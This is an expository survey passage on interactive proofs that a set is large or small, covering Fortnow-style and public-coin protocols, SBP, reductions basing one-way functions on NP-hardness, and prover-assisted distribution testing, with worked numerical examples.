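For N = 2⁴⁰ and K = 2³⁰, the verifier needs at least 341 membership queries, even with the best possible prover. Without a prover, it can use 1,200 queries to test random candidates and accept if at most one belongs to the set. This test accepts a set of 2³⁰ elements with probability 0.67 and a set of 2³¹ elements with probability 0.32. A prover can therefore reduce the number of queries by a factor of less than 4.

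A wider gap helps the verifier only as much as it would help without a prover. If the verifier has to reject only sets of gK elements or more, D can have (g − 1)K elements and the bound becomes (N − K)/(3(g − 1)K). For 2¹⁰⁰ solutions among 2³⁰⁰ candidates and g equal to one million, the bound is still about 2¹⁷⁸ queries.

A prover is also of little help to a quantum verifier. Such a verifier can query many elements in superposition, and the same imitation argument then gives a lower bound of order √(N/K) queries. Aaronson and colleagues report that a known quantum algorithm needs only about that many queries without any prover.

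A prover cannot use the same imitation to make a set look twice as large as it is. It would have to act like the honest prover for a larger set, but in the set lower-bound protocol that prover sends elements, and the verifier tests each one. Any element outside the true set fails the test. The verifier makes one query per challenge, and about 141 challenges bring both errors below 1/3, whether the claimed size is 2³⁰ or 2¹⁰⁰. By contrast, proving that a set has at most 2¹⁰⁰ elements among 2³⁰⁰ candidates, with the same factor-of-2 gap, takes more than 2¹⁹⁸ queries.

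### When the verifier can run a sampler

These limits are consistent with Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem, which converts private-coin protocols into public-coin ones. The theorem applies only if the verifier's secrets come from its own coin tosses. Fortnow's private-coin protocol for proving that a set is small uses a secret sample from S, and the verifier needs a program that samples S to produce one from coin tosses. The theorem therefore doesn't turn Fortnow's protocol into a public-coin protocol that needs only a membership test.

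Given a program C that turns ℓ coin tosses into a uniformly random element of S, we can construct a public-coin proof that S is small. Each element of S comes from exactly 2^ℓ/|S| coin strings, which we call its preimages. If S has at most K elements, each has at least 2^ℓ/K preimages. If S has 2K or more elements, each has at most half that many preimages. We can therefore prove that S is small by proving that an element's set of preimages is large.

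The protocol has two steps:

1. The prover names any element x of S.
2. The parties run the set lower-bound protocol on the preimages of x, with claimed size 2^ℓ/K.

The verifier tests whether a coin string is a preimage of x by running C on it. The prover gains nothing by its choice of x, because all elements of S have equally many preimages and anything outside S has none. With ℓ = 100 and K = 2³⁰, the verifier has to distinguish 2⁷⁰ preimages from 2⁶⁹ or fewer. As before, 590 rounds reduce the chance of error to 1%. The verifier runs C at most 590 times and keeps nothing secret.

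The relabelled graphs from the earlier sections are an example. The program C applies a random relabelling to a fixed graph G, which produces every labelled copy of G with the same probability. The preimages of a copy are the relabellings that produce it, and each copy has as many preimages as G has automorphisms. Proving that G has few different copies therefore amounts to proving that it has many automorphisms.

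The conversion depends on C being uniform. If one element came from half of all coin strings, the prover could name it and "prove" that S has at most two elements. The verifier can prevent this by tossing coins in public and using the element that C produces from them. The protocol then shows that a typical output has a probability of roughly 1/K or more. At most about K elements can be that likely, and they carry most of the probability, but S may contain any number of rarer ones. A biased secret sample has the same weakness.

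So the ability to sample S matters more than whether the coins are public or private. Code for a uniform sampler is enough for a public-coin proof, while a membership test is not enough even with private coins. (Samples that come from nature are a different matter, because nobody can inspect the coins that produced them.)

### SBP, the class of large sets

Böhler, Glaßer and Meister (2002), in *Error-bounded probabilistic computations between MA and AM*, define a complexity class for the problem of showing that a set is large, called SBP (small bounded-error probability). A problem is in SBP if we can turn each input into a threshold K and a set with a quick membership test, such that the set has more than K elements when the answer is yes and fewer than K/2 when it is no. The blog Computational Complexity's *Complexity Classes of the Week* (2003) adds that replacing the factor of 2 with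 one that grows exponentially in any fixed power of the input length doesn't change the class. Taking repeated products of the set with itself provides the wider gap.

The name comes from another view of the same definition. A randomised algorithm can pick a random candidate and accept if it belongs to the set. The acceptance probability, |S|/N, may be tiny, but it is at least twice as large for yes instances as for no instances.

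SBP lies between the proof classes MA and AM. It is contained in AM because the prover can show that a set is large after seeing the verifier's coins. Böhler and his co-authors prove this containment with Sipser's lists of colliding elements. In MA, the smaller class, the prover sends a certificate before the verifier tosses coins to check it.

To show that SBP contains MA, we can count the pairs of a certificate and a coin string that the verifier accepts. Suppose certificates have 100 bits, and repetition has reduced the verifier's error to 2⁻¹⁰². If the answer is yes, some certificate passes for at least 3/4 of the coin strings, so the number of accepted pairs is at least 3/4 of the number of coin strings. If the answer is no, each of the 2¹⁰⁰ certificates passes for at most a 2⁻¹⁰² fraction of the coin strings, so the number of accepted pairs is at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰² = 1/4 of the number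 of coin strings. There are at least three times as many accepted pairs in the yes case as in the no case, so the answer depends on whether the set of accepted pairs is large.

The complement of an SBP problem asks whether a set is small. If SBP were closed under complement, these problems would also be in SBP, and therefore in AM. Since SBP contains NP, AM would then contain coNP and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Böhler and colleagues also construct an oracle for which SBP is not closed under complement when every machine can query it. A proof of closure would therefore have to use information about the membership test beyond its answers.

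SBP does allow the prover to show that at least one of two sets is large. Suppose the sets S₁ and S₂ have thresholds K₁ and K₂, and taking products has widened the gap to a factor of 4. We take K₂ copies of every element of S₁ and K₁ copies of every element of S₂. The total exceeds 4K₁K₂ if either set is more than 4 times as large as its threshold, and is less than 2K₁K₂ if both are below their thresholds.

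Showing that both sets are large is harder to express as a single count, because a very large set can make up for a very small one in a sum or a product. The reference entry *SBP* lists an oracle, found in 2015, relative to which SBP is not closed under intersection. An AM protocol avoids this difficulty by running the set lower-bound protocol once for each set.

If the threshold is itself the size of a set, the problem is to decide whether one set is larger than another, given a membership test for each. Böhler and colleagues show that this gives the class BPP_path, which Yenjo Han and others had introduced earlier. The set T shows why this class contains coNP. T is smaller than a fixed set of 2ᵐ⁻¹ elements if φ is unsatisfiable, and larger otherwise. Fortnow's comparison protocol is consistent with this because it requires a secret sample from the set that the prover claims is smaller.

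The evidence that SBP differs from its neighbours MA and AM is much weaker than the evidence against short proofs of smallness. It comes from oracles, and Aaronson and colleagues point out that NP, MA, SBP and AM would be equal under plausible assumptions about removing randomness from algorithms. Every true claim that a set is large, with a suitable gap, would then have a short written certificate, but true claims that a set is small still would not, unless NP equalled coNP.

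### When the proof comes before the coins

In the set lower-bound protocol, the prover sees the verifier's coins before it replies. If the prover instead sends a single message in advance, the lower bound of Aaronson and colleagues applies. To show that a set has at least 2w elements rather than at most w, either the message must have length of order w, even if it is quantum, or the verifier must make about √(N/w) membership queries.

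Two simple protocols come close to this limit, and no intermediate protocol does substantially better. The prover can send 2w different elements, and the verifier can test a few of them at random. If the set has only w elements, at least half of the listed elements are not in it. Alternatively, the verifier can ignore the prover and run the quantum counting algorithm.

Earlier lower bounds for one-message quantum proofs all relied on the quantum version of SBP, whose algorithms may accept with tiny probabilities. Any problem with an efficient one-message quantum proof also has an efficient algorithm of this type, so showing that no such algorithm exists rules out the proof. Approximate counting needed a different argument because it has such an algorithm, which picks a random candidate and tests it with a single query.

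Aaronson and colleagues therefore consider two sets and ask whether both are large. If there were short proofs that a single set is large, a prover could send a proof for each of the two, and the two-set problem would also have an efficient algorithm with tiny acceptance probabilities. They show that no such algorithm exists.

An algorithm that makes T queries accepts with a probability that we can write as a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the sizes x and y of the two sets. After rescaling, the polynomial is at least 2 if both sets are large, and between 0 and 1 if either is small. Now let x = 2wt and y = 2w/t, and increase t from 1. At t = 1, both sets have 2w elements. From t = 2 onwards, y is at most w, so the polynomial has to drop to 1 or below and remain there until x reaches N. A low-degree polynomial cannot drop so sharply and then stay within bounds over such a long range. The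 required degree is of order √(N/w). (Real sets have whole numbers of elements, which complicates the argument and limits this bound for two sets to the smaller of w and √(N/w). A further step gives the sharper result for one-message proofs.)

There is therefore an oracle relative to which some SBP problems have no efficient one-message quantum proof. Relative to this oracle, interaction helps in showing that a set is large, because a classical verifier that sends its coins first can check claims that a quantum verifier cannot check from a proof prepared in advance.

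### What more rounds buy

The theorem of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos assumes a fixed number of messages because reordering messages makes them longer. Each time the verifier's coins move ahead of a message from the prover, the error must become small enough to allow for every message the prover might send, which takes many more coins. Selman and Sengupta (2004), in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapse the Exponential Hierarchy*, calculate that a public-coin protocol with m messages of at most L bits each becomes a two-message protocol with a number of coins proportional to Lᵐ⁻¹. For messages of 1,000 bits, that is on the order of 10⁶ coins with three messages and 10²⁷ with ten.

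For a fixed m, the length of the messages remains polynomial. If m grows like a power of log n, where n is the input length, the messages grow faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Selman and Sengupta show that if coNP had interactive proofs with this many rounds, the exponential hierarchy would collapse to its third level. This hierarchy has the same alternation of "there is" and "for every" as the polynomial hierarchy, but the strings may be exponentially long. Pavan and Vinodchandran improve the result by applying the reordering argument directly to the longer messages. They show that, under the same assumption, the whole exponential hierarchy would lie in the exponential-time version of AM. Pavan, Selman and colleagues (2007) then published a joint journal version under Selman and Sengupta's title.

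A collapse of the exponential hierarchy is somewhat weaker evidence than a collapse of the polynomial hierarchy, because the polynomial collapse implies the exponential one and nobody knows whether the reverse holds. Still, allowing a power of log n rounds instead of a constant number is unlikely to make small sets easy to certify.

The prover can prove the exact number of satisfying assignments, and therefore any upper bound, in a number of rounds proportional to the number of variables. The method, from *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* by Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, replaces the formula with a polynomial that equals 1 at satisfying assignments and 0 at all others, and then evaluates it at numbers other than 0 and 1.

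The formula "x or y" has three satisfying assignments. The corresponding polynomial is p(x, y) = x + y − xy, and all calculations are modulo the prime 101. Suppose the prover falsely claims that there are only two satisfying assignments.

1. The verifier asks for p(X, 0) + p(X, 1) as a polynomial in X. The correct answer is X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs them to add up to 2, so it has to send something else, such as the constant 1.
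2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for X, say 5. The prover is now committed to the claim that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) is 1, although it is 6.
3. The verifier asks for p(5, Y) as a polynomial in Y. The correct answer is 5 − 4Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. The prover again has to send something else.
4. The verifier picks a random number for Y, calculates p(5, Y) itself and compares.

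Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at at most one point, so in each round the false claim becomes true by chance with probability at most 1/101. Overall, the prover escapes detection with probability below 2%. Each additional variable adds one round. Longer formulas give polynomials of higher degree, which can agree at more points, so the verifier uses a larger prime.

The same idea works for permanents, which count the perfect matchings of a bipartite graph. Lecture notes from the University of Washington bound the error for an n × n matrix by n³ divided by the size of the field used in the calculations. With 100 vertices on each side, the field already needs more than 100! (about 10¹⁵⁸) elements to keep different counts distinct, so the error is below 10⁻¹⁵¹.

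The bound on membership queries doesn't apply here because the verifier's last step is to evaluate p at a point such as (5, 17). This point is not an assignment of true and false, so a black box that recognises satisfying assignments gives no answer there. Goldreich (2003) describes a 1994 result that shows the importance of having the formula. Relative to a random oracle, which answers each possible question by an independent coin toss fixed in advance, coNP does not have interactive proofs, even with polynomially many rounds. coNP does have such proofs when the verifier is given the formula itself.

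## Bounding preimage sizes without a secret sample, 2003 to 2013

Short protocols probably can't prove in general that a set is small. But if the verifier knows the combined size of several sets, it can turn lower bounds on some into upper bounds on the others without a secret sample. Researchers developed this method while studying a question about the foundations of cryptography.

### Can cryptography rest on NP-hardness?

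A function f is one-way if no fast algorithm can usually find a preimage of y = f(x) when x is random. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would imply that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm. Cryptographers would like to prove the converse, that if an NP-complete problem is hard, then one-way functions exist.

NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. Even if every fast algorithm fails on some formulas, one might still succeed on nearly all of them, and a cipher that an attacker can break for nearly all keys is useless. Bogdanov and Trevisan give the example of a function that takes a formula φ and an assignment, and outputs φ with one extra bit that records whether the assignment satisfies it. Inverting this function on every output is as hard as finding satisfying assignments, but inverting it is easy on average, because we can try random assignments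 until one gives the right bit. If a fraction p of the assignments satisfy φ, the bit is 1 with probability p, and the search then takes 1/p attempts on average, so this case adds at most one attempt to the overall average. The case where the bit is 0 also adds at most one, so the overall average is at most two attempts.

A security proof based on NP-hardness would normally use a reduction, an algorithm that decides whether a formula is satisfiable by querying an inverter. An inverter is any program that finds preimages for most random inputs. A non-adaptive reduction fixes all its queries in advance, while an adaptive one can base later queries on earlier answers.

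To show that no such reduction exists, we use an untrusted prover as the inverter. The verifier runs the reduction on a formula, sends its queries to the prover and checks each preimage by computing f. If this worked, the prover could convince the verifier in a few messages that a formula is unsatisfiable. AM would then contain coNP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

### Why the verifier needs to know preimage sizes

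If every y has exactly one preimage, the prover has no choice about its answers. Gilles Brassard used this in 1979 to show that inverting such a function is unlikely to be NP-hard.

A reduction can be vulnerable to a cheating prover even when its questions have only two preimages each. Akavia and colleagues modify a reduction so that it tosses n extra coins and asks n extra questions of this kind. It gives up if every answer matches its coin, for example the first preimage for heads and the second for tails. An inverter that cannot see the coins causes this with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but a prover that knows them can always cause it. In a short protocol the verifier can't reliably hide the coins, because the questions may reveal them, and with an adaptive reduction the prover needs them to work out the later questions.

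To keep the prover from choosing which preimage of y is used, the verifier can ask for all of them and use the alphabetically first. If there are too many to list, say 2⁶⁰, the verifier sends a random hash function and asks only for the preimages that hash to zero, choosing the hash length so that about 1,000 remain. The prover cannot add false preimages, but it can omit the first one so that the verifier uses a different one.

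The verifier therefore has to know how many preimages to expect. The set lower-bound protocol prevents the prover from claiming too many, but a prover that claims 2⁵⁹ preimages when there are 2⁶⁰ passes it and can then withhold half of the list. The verifier needs an upper bound to prevent this. Fortnow's protocol would require a secret preimage of y, but y comes from the reduction, and the verifier cannot find a preimage of it.

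### Three lower bounds that give three upper bounds

Suppose a function has 1,000 inputs and three outputs, a, b and c, with 500, 300 and 200 preimages respectively. The verifier knows the total but not how many preimages each output has. It asks the prover for three counts that add up to 1,000 and for a proof that each output has at least as many preimages as claimed.

If the prover claims only 200 preimages for b, it has to assign the missing 100 to a or c, and the lower-bound protocol then catches the exaggeration. With perfect lower bounds, the only claims that pass are 500, 300 and 200.

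Real lower bounds have some slack. Suppose the protocol guarantees only that each part has at least 95% of its claimed size. If the prover claims 500, 300 and 200, then b and c together have at least 475 elements, so a has at most 525. In the same way, b has at most 335 and c at most 240. In general, for a total T, a claim s and a slack of ε, the upper bound is

s + ε(T − s).

The error in each part's upper bound is the sum of the errors in the lower bounds for all the other parts, so the upper bound is weakest for the smallest part. The error is 5% for a, 12% for b and 20% for c. If the prover claimed that a part had one element, the verifier could conclude only that it had at most 50.

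Accepting claims that fall slightly short of the total loosens the upper bounds further. For claims of 490, 294 and 196, which add up to 980, the bounds rise to 534, 348 and 255.

Splitting the set into more parts doesn't increase the slack, because a prover who exaggerates the size of every part by 5% still exaggerates the total by only 5%. But all the lower bounds have to hold at once, so the verifier must divide the allowed chance of error among them. With 1,000 parts, each bound's chance of error must be below 1 in 100,000 to keep the overall chance below 1%.

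For any function on n-bit strings, the preimage sets of all its outputs contain 2ⁿ elements in total. But there may be exponentially many outputs, so the verifier cannot check them all and has to work with a sample of outputs and a known average.

### Averages in place of totals

Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow used a known average in 1993 to analyze reductions that make yes-or-no queries to an NP problem. They assumed that each query is uniformly random, whatever the input. The verifier receives this average, the fraction of all strings for which the answer is yes, as advice. It may be hard to compute, but it is the same for all inputs of a given length.

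The prover must supply a certificate for every yes, so it can lie only by answering no when the answer is yes. Suppose the verifier runs the reduction a million times with 10 questions each, and expects half of the 10 million answers to be yes. Chance deviations of more than 30,000 from the expected 5 million are extremely rare. If the verifier rejects whenever it gets fewer than 4.97 million yes answers, the prover can lie at most about 60,000 times without being caught. Those lies can affect at most about 6% of the runs, so the verifier can pick a run at random and trust its result.

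Bogdanov and Trevisan removed the assumption that the questions are uniformly random, in a 2003 conference paper whose journal version appeared in 2006. Suppose first that the reduction asks no question more than 10 times as often as uniform sampling would. The verifier then hides each of the reduction's questions among 10 random ones. Any question in the mixture is at least as likely to be random as to come from the reduction, so a prover that lies about the reduction's questions will also lie about many random ones. The verifier notices this because it knows the fraction of yes-answers among random strings.

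The verifier cannot hide more frequent questions, called heavy, in this way, but few strings can be heavy. If a heavy string is one that the reduction queries at least 1,000 times as often as uniform sampling would, at most one string in 1,000 is heavy. The verifier can answer no to all heavy questions, because the reduction has to work even if the answers are wrong for a small fraction of strings.

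The verifier recognises heavy questions by bounding, from above and below, the number of coin strings that produce each question, using its own coin string as the secret sample. Both bounds are needed because a prover that could overstate this number would make ordinary questions look heavy and have their answers changed to no, and one that could understate it would hide the heavy questions.

The upper bounds must be precise, which makes each of them unreliable. In Bogdanov and Trevisan's version of Fortnow's protocol, the prover replies with a list of elements that share the secret sample's hash value. If the set is only 10% larger than claimed, most of the elements with that hash value still fit on the list, so it usually includes the secret sample. A single false claim may pass up to 99% of the time, but the chance that 500 such claims all pass is below 0.4%. The verifier can tolerate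 a few false claims because it only needs the fraction of heavy questions. It also picks the threshold for "heavy" at random, because otherwise all questions might lie too close to the threshold for the protocol to classify them.

Bogdanov and Trevisan conclude that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level if there were a non-adaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem to solving some NP problem on average. Inverting a one-way function is one such average-case problem.

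### Generating the average instead of receiving it

Akavia and colleagues avoid the advice by studying inversion directly. For a one-way function f, the verifier can pick a random x and compute y = f(x), which gives it a question y and a secret preimage x. Fortnow's protocol then works, and the verifier can check the average of log₂(number of preimages) over such questions.

Suppose the reduction's questions all have the same distribution, and the base-2 logarithm of a question's preimage count averages 20. The logarithms for 1,000 questions should add up to about 20,000. Suppose also that chance moves the true sum by at most 20, that the verifier accepts a claimed sum of 19,980 or more, and that the lower-bound protocol limits the prover's total exaggeration to 10. The prover's understatements can then add up to at most 50. Halving a preimage count lowers its logarithm by 1, so the prover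 can understate at most 50 counts by a factor of 2 or more. The verifier has no secret preimage for any of these questions. Akavia and colleagues call the method "confidence by comparison".

If the reduction's questions have a different distribution, the verifier mixes them with questions generated from its own random inputs. The prover must commit to all preimage counts before the verifier reveals which questions it generated and demands upper-bound proofs for them. The verifier's secret samples for its own questions thus also guard against false counts for the reduction's questions, for which it has no samples. As before, the verifier treats heavy questions separately, here by pretending that they have no preimage.

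Akavia and colleagues use this method to show that a non-adaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem to inverting any function f on average would put coNP in AM. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, a stronger consequence than the one Bogdanov and Trevisan derived.

### Counting the outputs as well

The comparison still needs secret samples to establish the average. Haitner, Mahmoody-Ghidary and Xiao (2009), in *A constant-round public-coin protocol for sampling with size, and applications*, remove them too. Their verifier has a set whose approximate size it knows and a program that divides the set into parts. Using only public coins, it obtains a random element of the set and the approximate size of the part containing that element.

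The published version of 2010 checks a histogram that shows what share of the inputs belongs to preimage sets of each size. The check needs only lower bounds. Take a function on 20-bit strings with 2¹⁰ outputs, each of which has 2¹⁰ preimages:

- If the prover claims 2¹² preimages per output, the verifier computes f on random inputs and asks for proofs that the resulting outputs have that many. The prover fails.
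- If the prover claims only 2⁸ preimages per output, there must be 2¹² outputs to account for all 2²⁰ inputs. The verifier asks for a proof that there are that many outputs, and the prover fails again.

When the sizes differ, the verifier tests the number of outputs at each level of the histogram. The prover can still be slightly wrong about many outputs or very wrong about a few. The protocol limits the total error, measured by the "earth mover's distance", which is the work needed to turn the claimed histogram into the true one if its bars were heaps of earth.

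Holenstein and Künzler (2013), in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, use this histogram to simplify Bogdanov and Trevisan's proof. After checking the histogram, the verifier can read the fraction of heavy questions from it without any secret coin strings.

Haitner and his co-authors used their protocol to study commitment schemes, the digital equivalent of sealed envelopes. They considered schemes that use a fixed number of messages and hide the committed value even from an opponent with unlimited computing power. If a reduction that makes its queries in a fixed number of batches could base the security of such a scheme on an NP-complete problem, coNP would again be in AM. Later batches may depend on earlier answers, so this result covers some adaptive reductions.

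### Adaptive reductions and a corrected proof

In 2006, Akavia and colleagues also announced a result for all adaptive reductions, provided that f is size-verifiable, meaning that a short protocol can prove how many preimages any output has. Multiplication of two whole numbers is size-verifiable because the prime factorisation of the product shows how many preimages it has. For example, 12 = 2² × 3 has six divisors, and therefore six ordered pairs of factors.

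Their verifier sends the coins and hash functions for many runs of the reduction at once. The prover returns the hashed lists of preimages, and the verifier checks that the lists are long enough on average. *Errata for: On Basing One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness* (Akavia, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) reports a gap in this argument. By omitting a preimage early in a run, the prover can influence which question comes next. Since it already knows all the hash functions, it can steer towards a question for which unusually many preimages hash to zero. The surplus raises the average and hides omissions in other runs. The proof remained valid for functions with few enough preimages to list in full, and the error did not affect the result on non-adaptive reductions.

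Bogdanov and Brzuska (2014) prove the original claim in a few pages in *On Basing Size-Verifiable One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness*. They imagine an inverter that returns a uniformly random preimage, and have the prover show that the reduction would reach the claimed result in a large share of all possible runs. They do not force the prover to give particular answers.

Suppose the reduction tosses one coin and makes one query. Heads leads to a query with two preimages, and tails to one with four. There are six runs, but each of the two runs after heads has probability 1/4, while each of the four after tails has probability 1/8. Bogdanov and Brzuska therefore count each run after heads twice, which gives eight equally likely copies. The share of copies that end in a given answer is then the probability of that answer. For larger reductions, the prover uses the set lower-bound protocol to show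 that this share is at least 2/3 rather than at most 1/2.

The number of copies of a run is inversely proportional to the number of preimages at each step, so a prover could give a run too much weight by understating a preimage count. Overstating one would only weaken the prover's case. The proof therefore needs only upper bounds on the preimage counts, and for size-verifiable functions these have short proofs by assumption. Other functions may not have such proofs, and in 2013 Holenstein and Künzler listed extending Bogdanov and Trevisan's result to adaptive reductions as an important open question.

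These results don't rule out basing cryptography on other worst-case assumptions. The security of many lattice-based systems rests on the worst-case hardness of problems that are probably not NP-complete, because both yes-answers and no-answers have short certificates. The results also don't apply to reductions that read the inverter's code instead of only querying it. More recently, Ilango and Lombardi have proposed using obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it computes, to turn worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. Their worst-case assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP.

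### When only the prover knows the distribution

In the protocol of Haitner and colleagues, the verifier has the program that generates the distribution, and it gets an accurate probability for the element it draws. Holenstein and Künzler study the case where only the prover knows the distribution. Their verifier outputs an element x and a number p. If the prover is honest, x comes from almost exactly the right distribution, and p is the probability of x.

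With unlimited time, the prover could send a complete list of elements and their probabilities. The verifier would check that the probabilities add up to 1 and draw an element x according to them. Even if the list were false, the probability p it gives for x would be the exact chance of drawing x from it. We might therefore hope that p is always close to the overall chance that the verifier outputs x.

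Two simple strategies show that no protocol can guarantee this. In one, the prover tosses a coin. On heads it behaves honestly for a distribution in which x and y have probability 1/2 each, and on tails for one that always gives x. The verifier then produces three results:

| Output | Number p | How often this result occurs | Overall chance of the element |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
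| x | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| y | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The number 1/2 is too low for x and too high for y. In the other strategy, the prover makes the verifier reject half the time and is honest otherwise, so every element appears half as often as p indicates.

Holenstein and Künzler therefore prove a weaker guarantee. For every element x,

Σₚ Pr[the verifier outputs (x, p)]/p ≤ 1 + ε + δ,

where ε and δ are small error terms, and the bound leaves out bad runs with a total probability of at most ε. In the table, the sum for x is (1/4)/(1/2) + (1/2)/1 = 1. Equivalently, among the runs that output x, the ratio of its overall chance to p averages at most about 1. In this sense, p is an upper bound on average.

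To make the protocol efficient, the prover sends only a histogram of the probabilities. The verifier picks a range of probabilities according to its weight and sends a hash function. The prover lists the elements in that range that hash to zero, grouped by probability. The verifier checks the size of each group and draws an element.

A dishonest prover could label x with one probability when the verifier picks one range and with another when the verifier picks the next. Each label can add 1 to the sum. Holenstein and Künzler leave gaps between the ranges, so that the two labels differ by a large factor. The verifier then almost never outputs x with the smaller label, and these rare cases count as bad runs. The verifier also shifts the gaps at random so that every element has a chance of appearing.

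Narrower gaps reduce δ but require wider ranges and longer lists. The verifier's running time is polynomial in n × (1/ε)^(1/δ). For ε = 1%, (1/ε)^(1/δ) is 10,000 if δ = 1/2 and 10²⁰ if δ = 1/10.

### Another way to make private coins public

This average upper bound is enough to convert private-coin proofs into public-coin ones. Suppose the original verifier tosses ℓ coins, sends a message m and receives a reply. In the new protocol, the parties sample a message m together with a number p, and the prover replies. They then sample a coin string r together with a number p′. The verifier accepts if r would have made the original verifier send m and accept the reply, and if p × p′ = 2^(−ℓ). With an honest prover, p is the fraction of coin strings that lead to m, and p′ is 1 divided by the number of such strings, so their product is 2^(−ℓ).

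Let A(m) be the number of coin strings that lead to m and to acceptance of the best possible reply. Once m and p are fixed, an accepted coin string must come with p′ = 2^(−ℓ)/p. Leaving out the error terms, the guarantee limits the chance of each such string to that value, so the verifier accepts with probability at most A(m) × 2^(−ℓ)/p. Averaging over all pairs (m, p) gives at most

Σₘ A(m) × 2^(−ℓ) × Σₚ Pr[(m, p)]/p ≤ Σₘ A(m) × 2^(−ℓ) ≤ s,

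where s is the soundness of the original protocol. The division by p, which looked odd in the guarantee, is exactly what this calculation needs.

With the error terms included, the soundness error of a k-round protocol rises from s to at most (1 + ε + δ)^(k+1) × s + (k + 1)ε. For k = 1, s = 10% and ε = 1%, this bound is about 25% if δ = 1/2 and 14% if δ = 1/10. The new verifier runs the original verifier's program only once. In Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion, one run is enough only if the original error is at most ℓ^(−12k²), as Holenstein and Künzler state it, which is 10⁻²⁴ for one round (k = 1) and 100 coins (ℓ = 100). Otherwise, the verifier must first repeat the original protocol to reduce the error.

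But this protocol needs 4k + 3 rounds instead of k + 2, and its sampling steps become very slow when δ is small. Holenstein and Künzler leave open whether a protocol with a fixed number of rounds could give the same guarantee in time polynomial in n/(εδ).

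## Verifying support size from samples, 2017 to 2026

Most of the protocols described so far give the verifier a membership test or the code of a sampler. A verifier that only draws random records from someone else's data has neither. It knows the records it has drawn exist, but it can't check whether any others do. Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, ask what an untrusted prover can prove to such a verifier.

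Chiesa and Gur's verifier receives independent samples from an unknown distribution D over a domain of N elements. The prover knows D completely but does not see the samples. The verifier cannot check the exact size of D's support, because the support may include elements so rare that they almost never appear in the samples. Chiesa and Gur therefore require the verifier to reject only those D that are at least ε away from every distribution satisfying the claim about support size. They measure this in total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, a uniform distribution over 2K elements is at least 1/2 away from every distribution with a support of at most K elements.

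Gregory and Paul Valiant showed in 2011 that estimating the support size without a prover takes on the order of N/log N samples. For N = 10¹², this is about 36 billion, ignoring constant factors. Flat distributions are easier because the verifier can look for repeats, which start to appear after about √K samples if the support has K elements.

### The easy direction reverses

A list of elements can prove only that a set is large when the verifier has a membership test, and only that it is small when the verifier has samples from the set.

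Suppose the prover claims that the support of a distribution D has at most N/2 elements. In Chiesa and Gur's simplest protocol, the prover sends a list of the support, and the verifier draws samples from D and rejects if any of them is missing from the list. If D is at distance at least 0.1 from every distribution with such a small support, any list of N/2 elements misses at least 10% of the probability, so the chance that 44 samples all appear on the list is below 1%. A long list doesn't prove that the support is large, however, because the prover can pad it with elements that have probability zero.

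No other proof shows this either, unless the verifier has enough samples not to need the prover. *Coherence in Property Testing* argues this for flat distributions by having a dishonest prover imitate an honest one. Let D be uniform over a set S of s elements, and suppose the prover claims a much larger support. It adds random elements to S to get a larger set L, then behaves as an honest prover would if D were uniform over L. As long as no sample repeats, the verifier holds a few different random elements of L, just as it would if the claim were true. Private coins and longer conversations don't help, because the prover's answers are exactly what an honest prover for L would give.

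The chance of a repeat among t samples from a set S of size s is at most t(t − 1)/(2s). To accept true claims with probability 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3, the verifier needs this chance to be at least 1/3. For a set of 2³⁰ elements, this requires about 26,800 samples. With 80,000 samples, the verifier would see a repeat about 95% of the time and could reject a claim that the support is vastly larger without a prover.

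Chiesa and Gur use a shorter argument for the claim that D is uniform over the whole domain. Only one distribution satisfies this claim, so the verifier knows in advance what an honest prover would say and can simulate the prover itself. Any such protocol can therefore be turned into a test that uses the same number of samples and no prover. Paninski showed in 2008 that such a test needs on the order of √N/ε² samples, which is at least about a million for N = 10¹².

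### Hiding samples among decoys

The list that proves a support is small may contain N/2 elements. A much shorter conversation is enough if the verifier can keep its coins private. *Coherence in Property Testing* describes a test adapted from work by Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum. In this test, the prover claims that D is uniform over N/3 elements, and the verifier must reject if D is uniform over 2N/3 elements.

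1. The verifier draws k samples from D and k decoys uniformly from the whole domain. It shuffles them and sends all 2k elements.
2. The prover marks the elements that are in the support.
3. The verifier accepts if the prover has marked all k real samples and at most 1.5k elements in total.

All the real samples are in the support, and so are some of the decoys. If the support has N/3 elements, it contains about a third of the decoys, so an honest prover marks about 1.33k elements. If the support has 2N/3 elements, it contains about 1.67k of the samples and decoys combined. A cheating prover then has to leave about 0.17k of these unmarked without leaving out a real sample. But it can't tell the real samples from the decoys in the support, since both are uniformly random elements of it.

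Take k = 60. For the smaller support, the prover marks about 80 elements on average, and the limit is 90. An honest prover exceeds the limit only if more than 30 decoys fall in the support, which happens about 0.3% of the time. For the larger support, about 100 elements belong to it, and the prover has to leave out 10. If exactly 40 of the 100 are decoys, all 10 omissions are decoys with probability

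(40/100) × (39/99) × … × (31/91) ≈ 1/20,000.

The number of decoys in the support varies, and is sometimes so low that the prover omits only one or two elements, or none. Allowing for this variation, the chance that a cheating prover passes is about 1%. If the elements are 40 bits long, the verifier sends 4,800 bits and the prover replies with 120 bits.

Fortnow's 1987 protocol would also work here, and it suits small supports too, because its hash value can have any length. Decoys are less flexible because the verifier has to send more of them as the support gets smaller. For example, if the support has 2³⁰ of 2⁴⁰ elements, only one decoy in 1,024 falls in it.

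### What the verifier loses by using public coins

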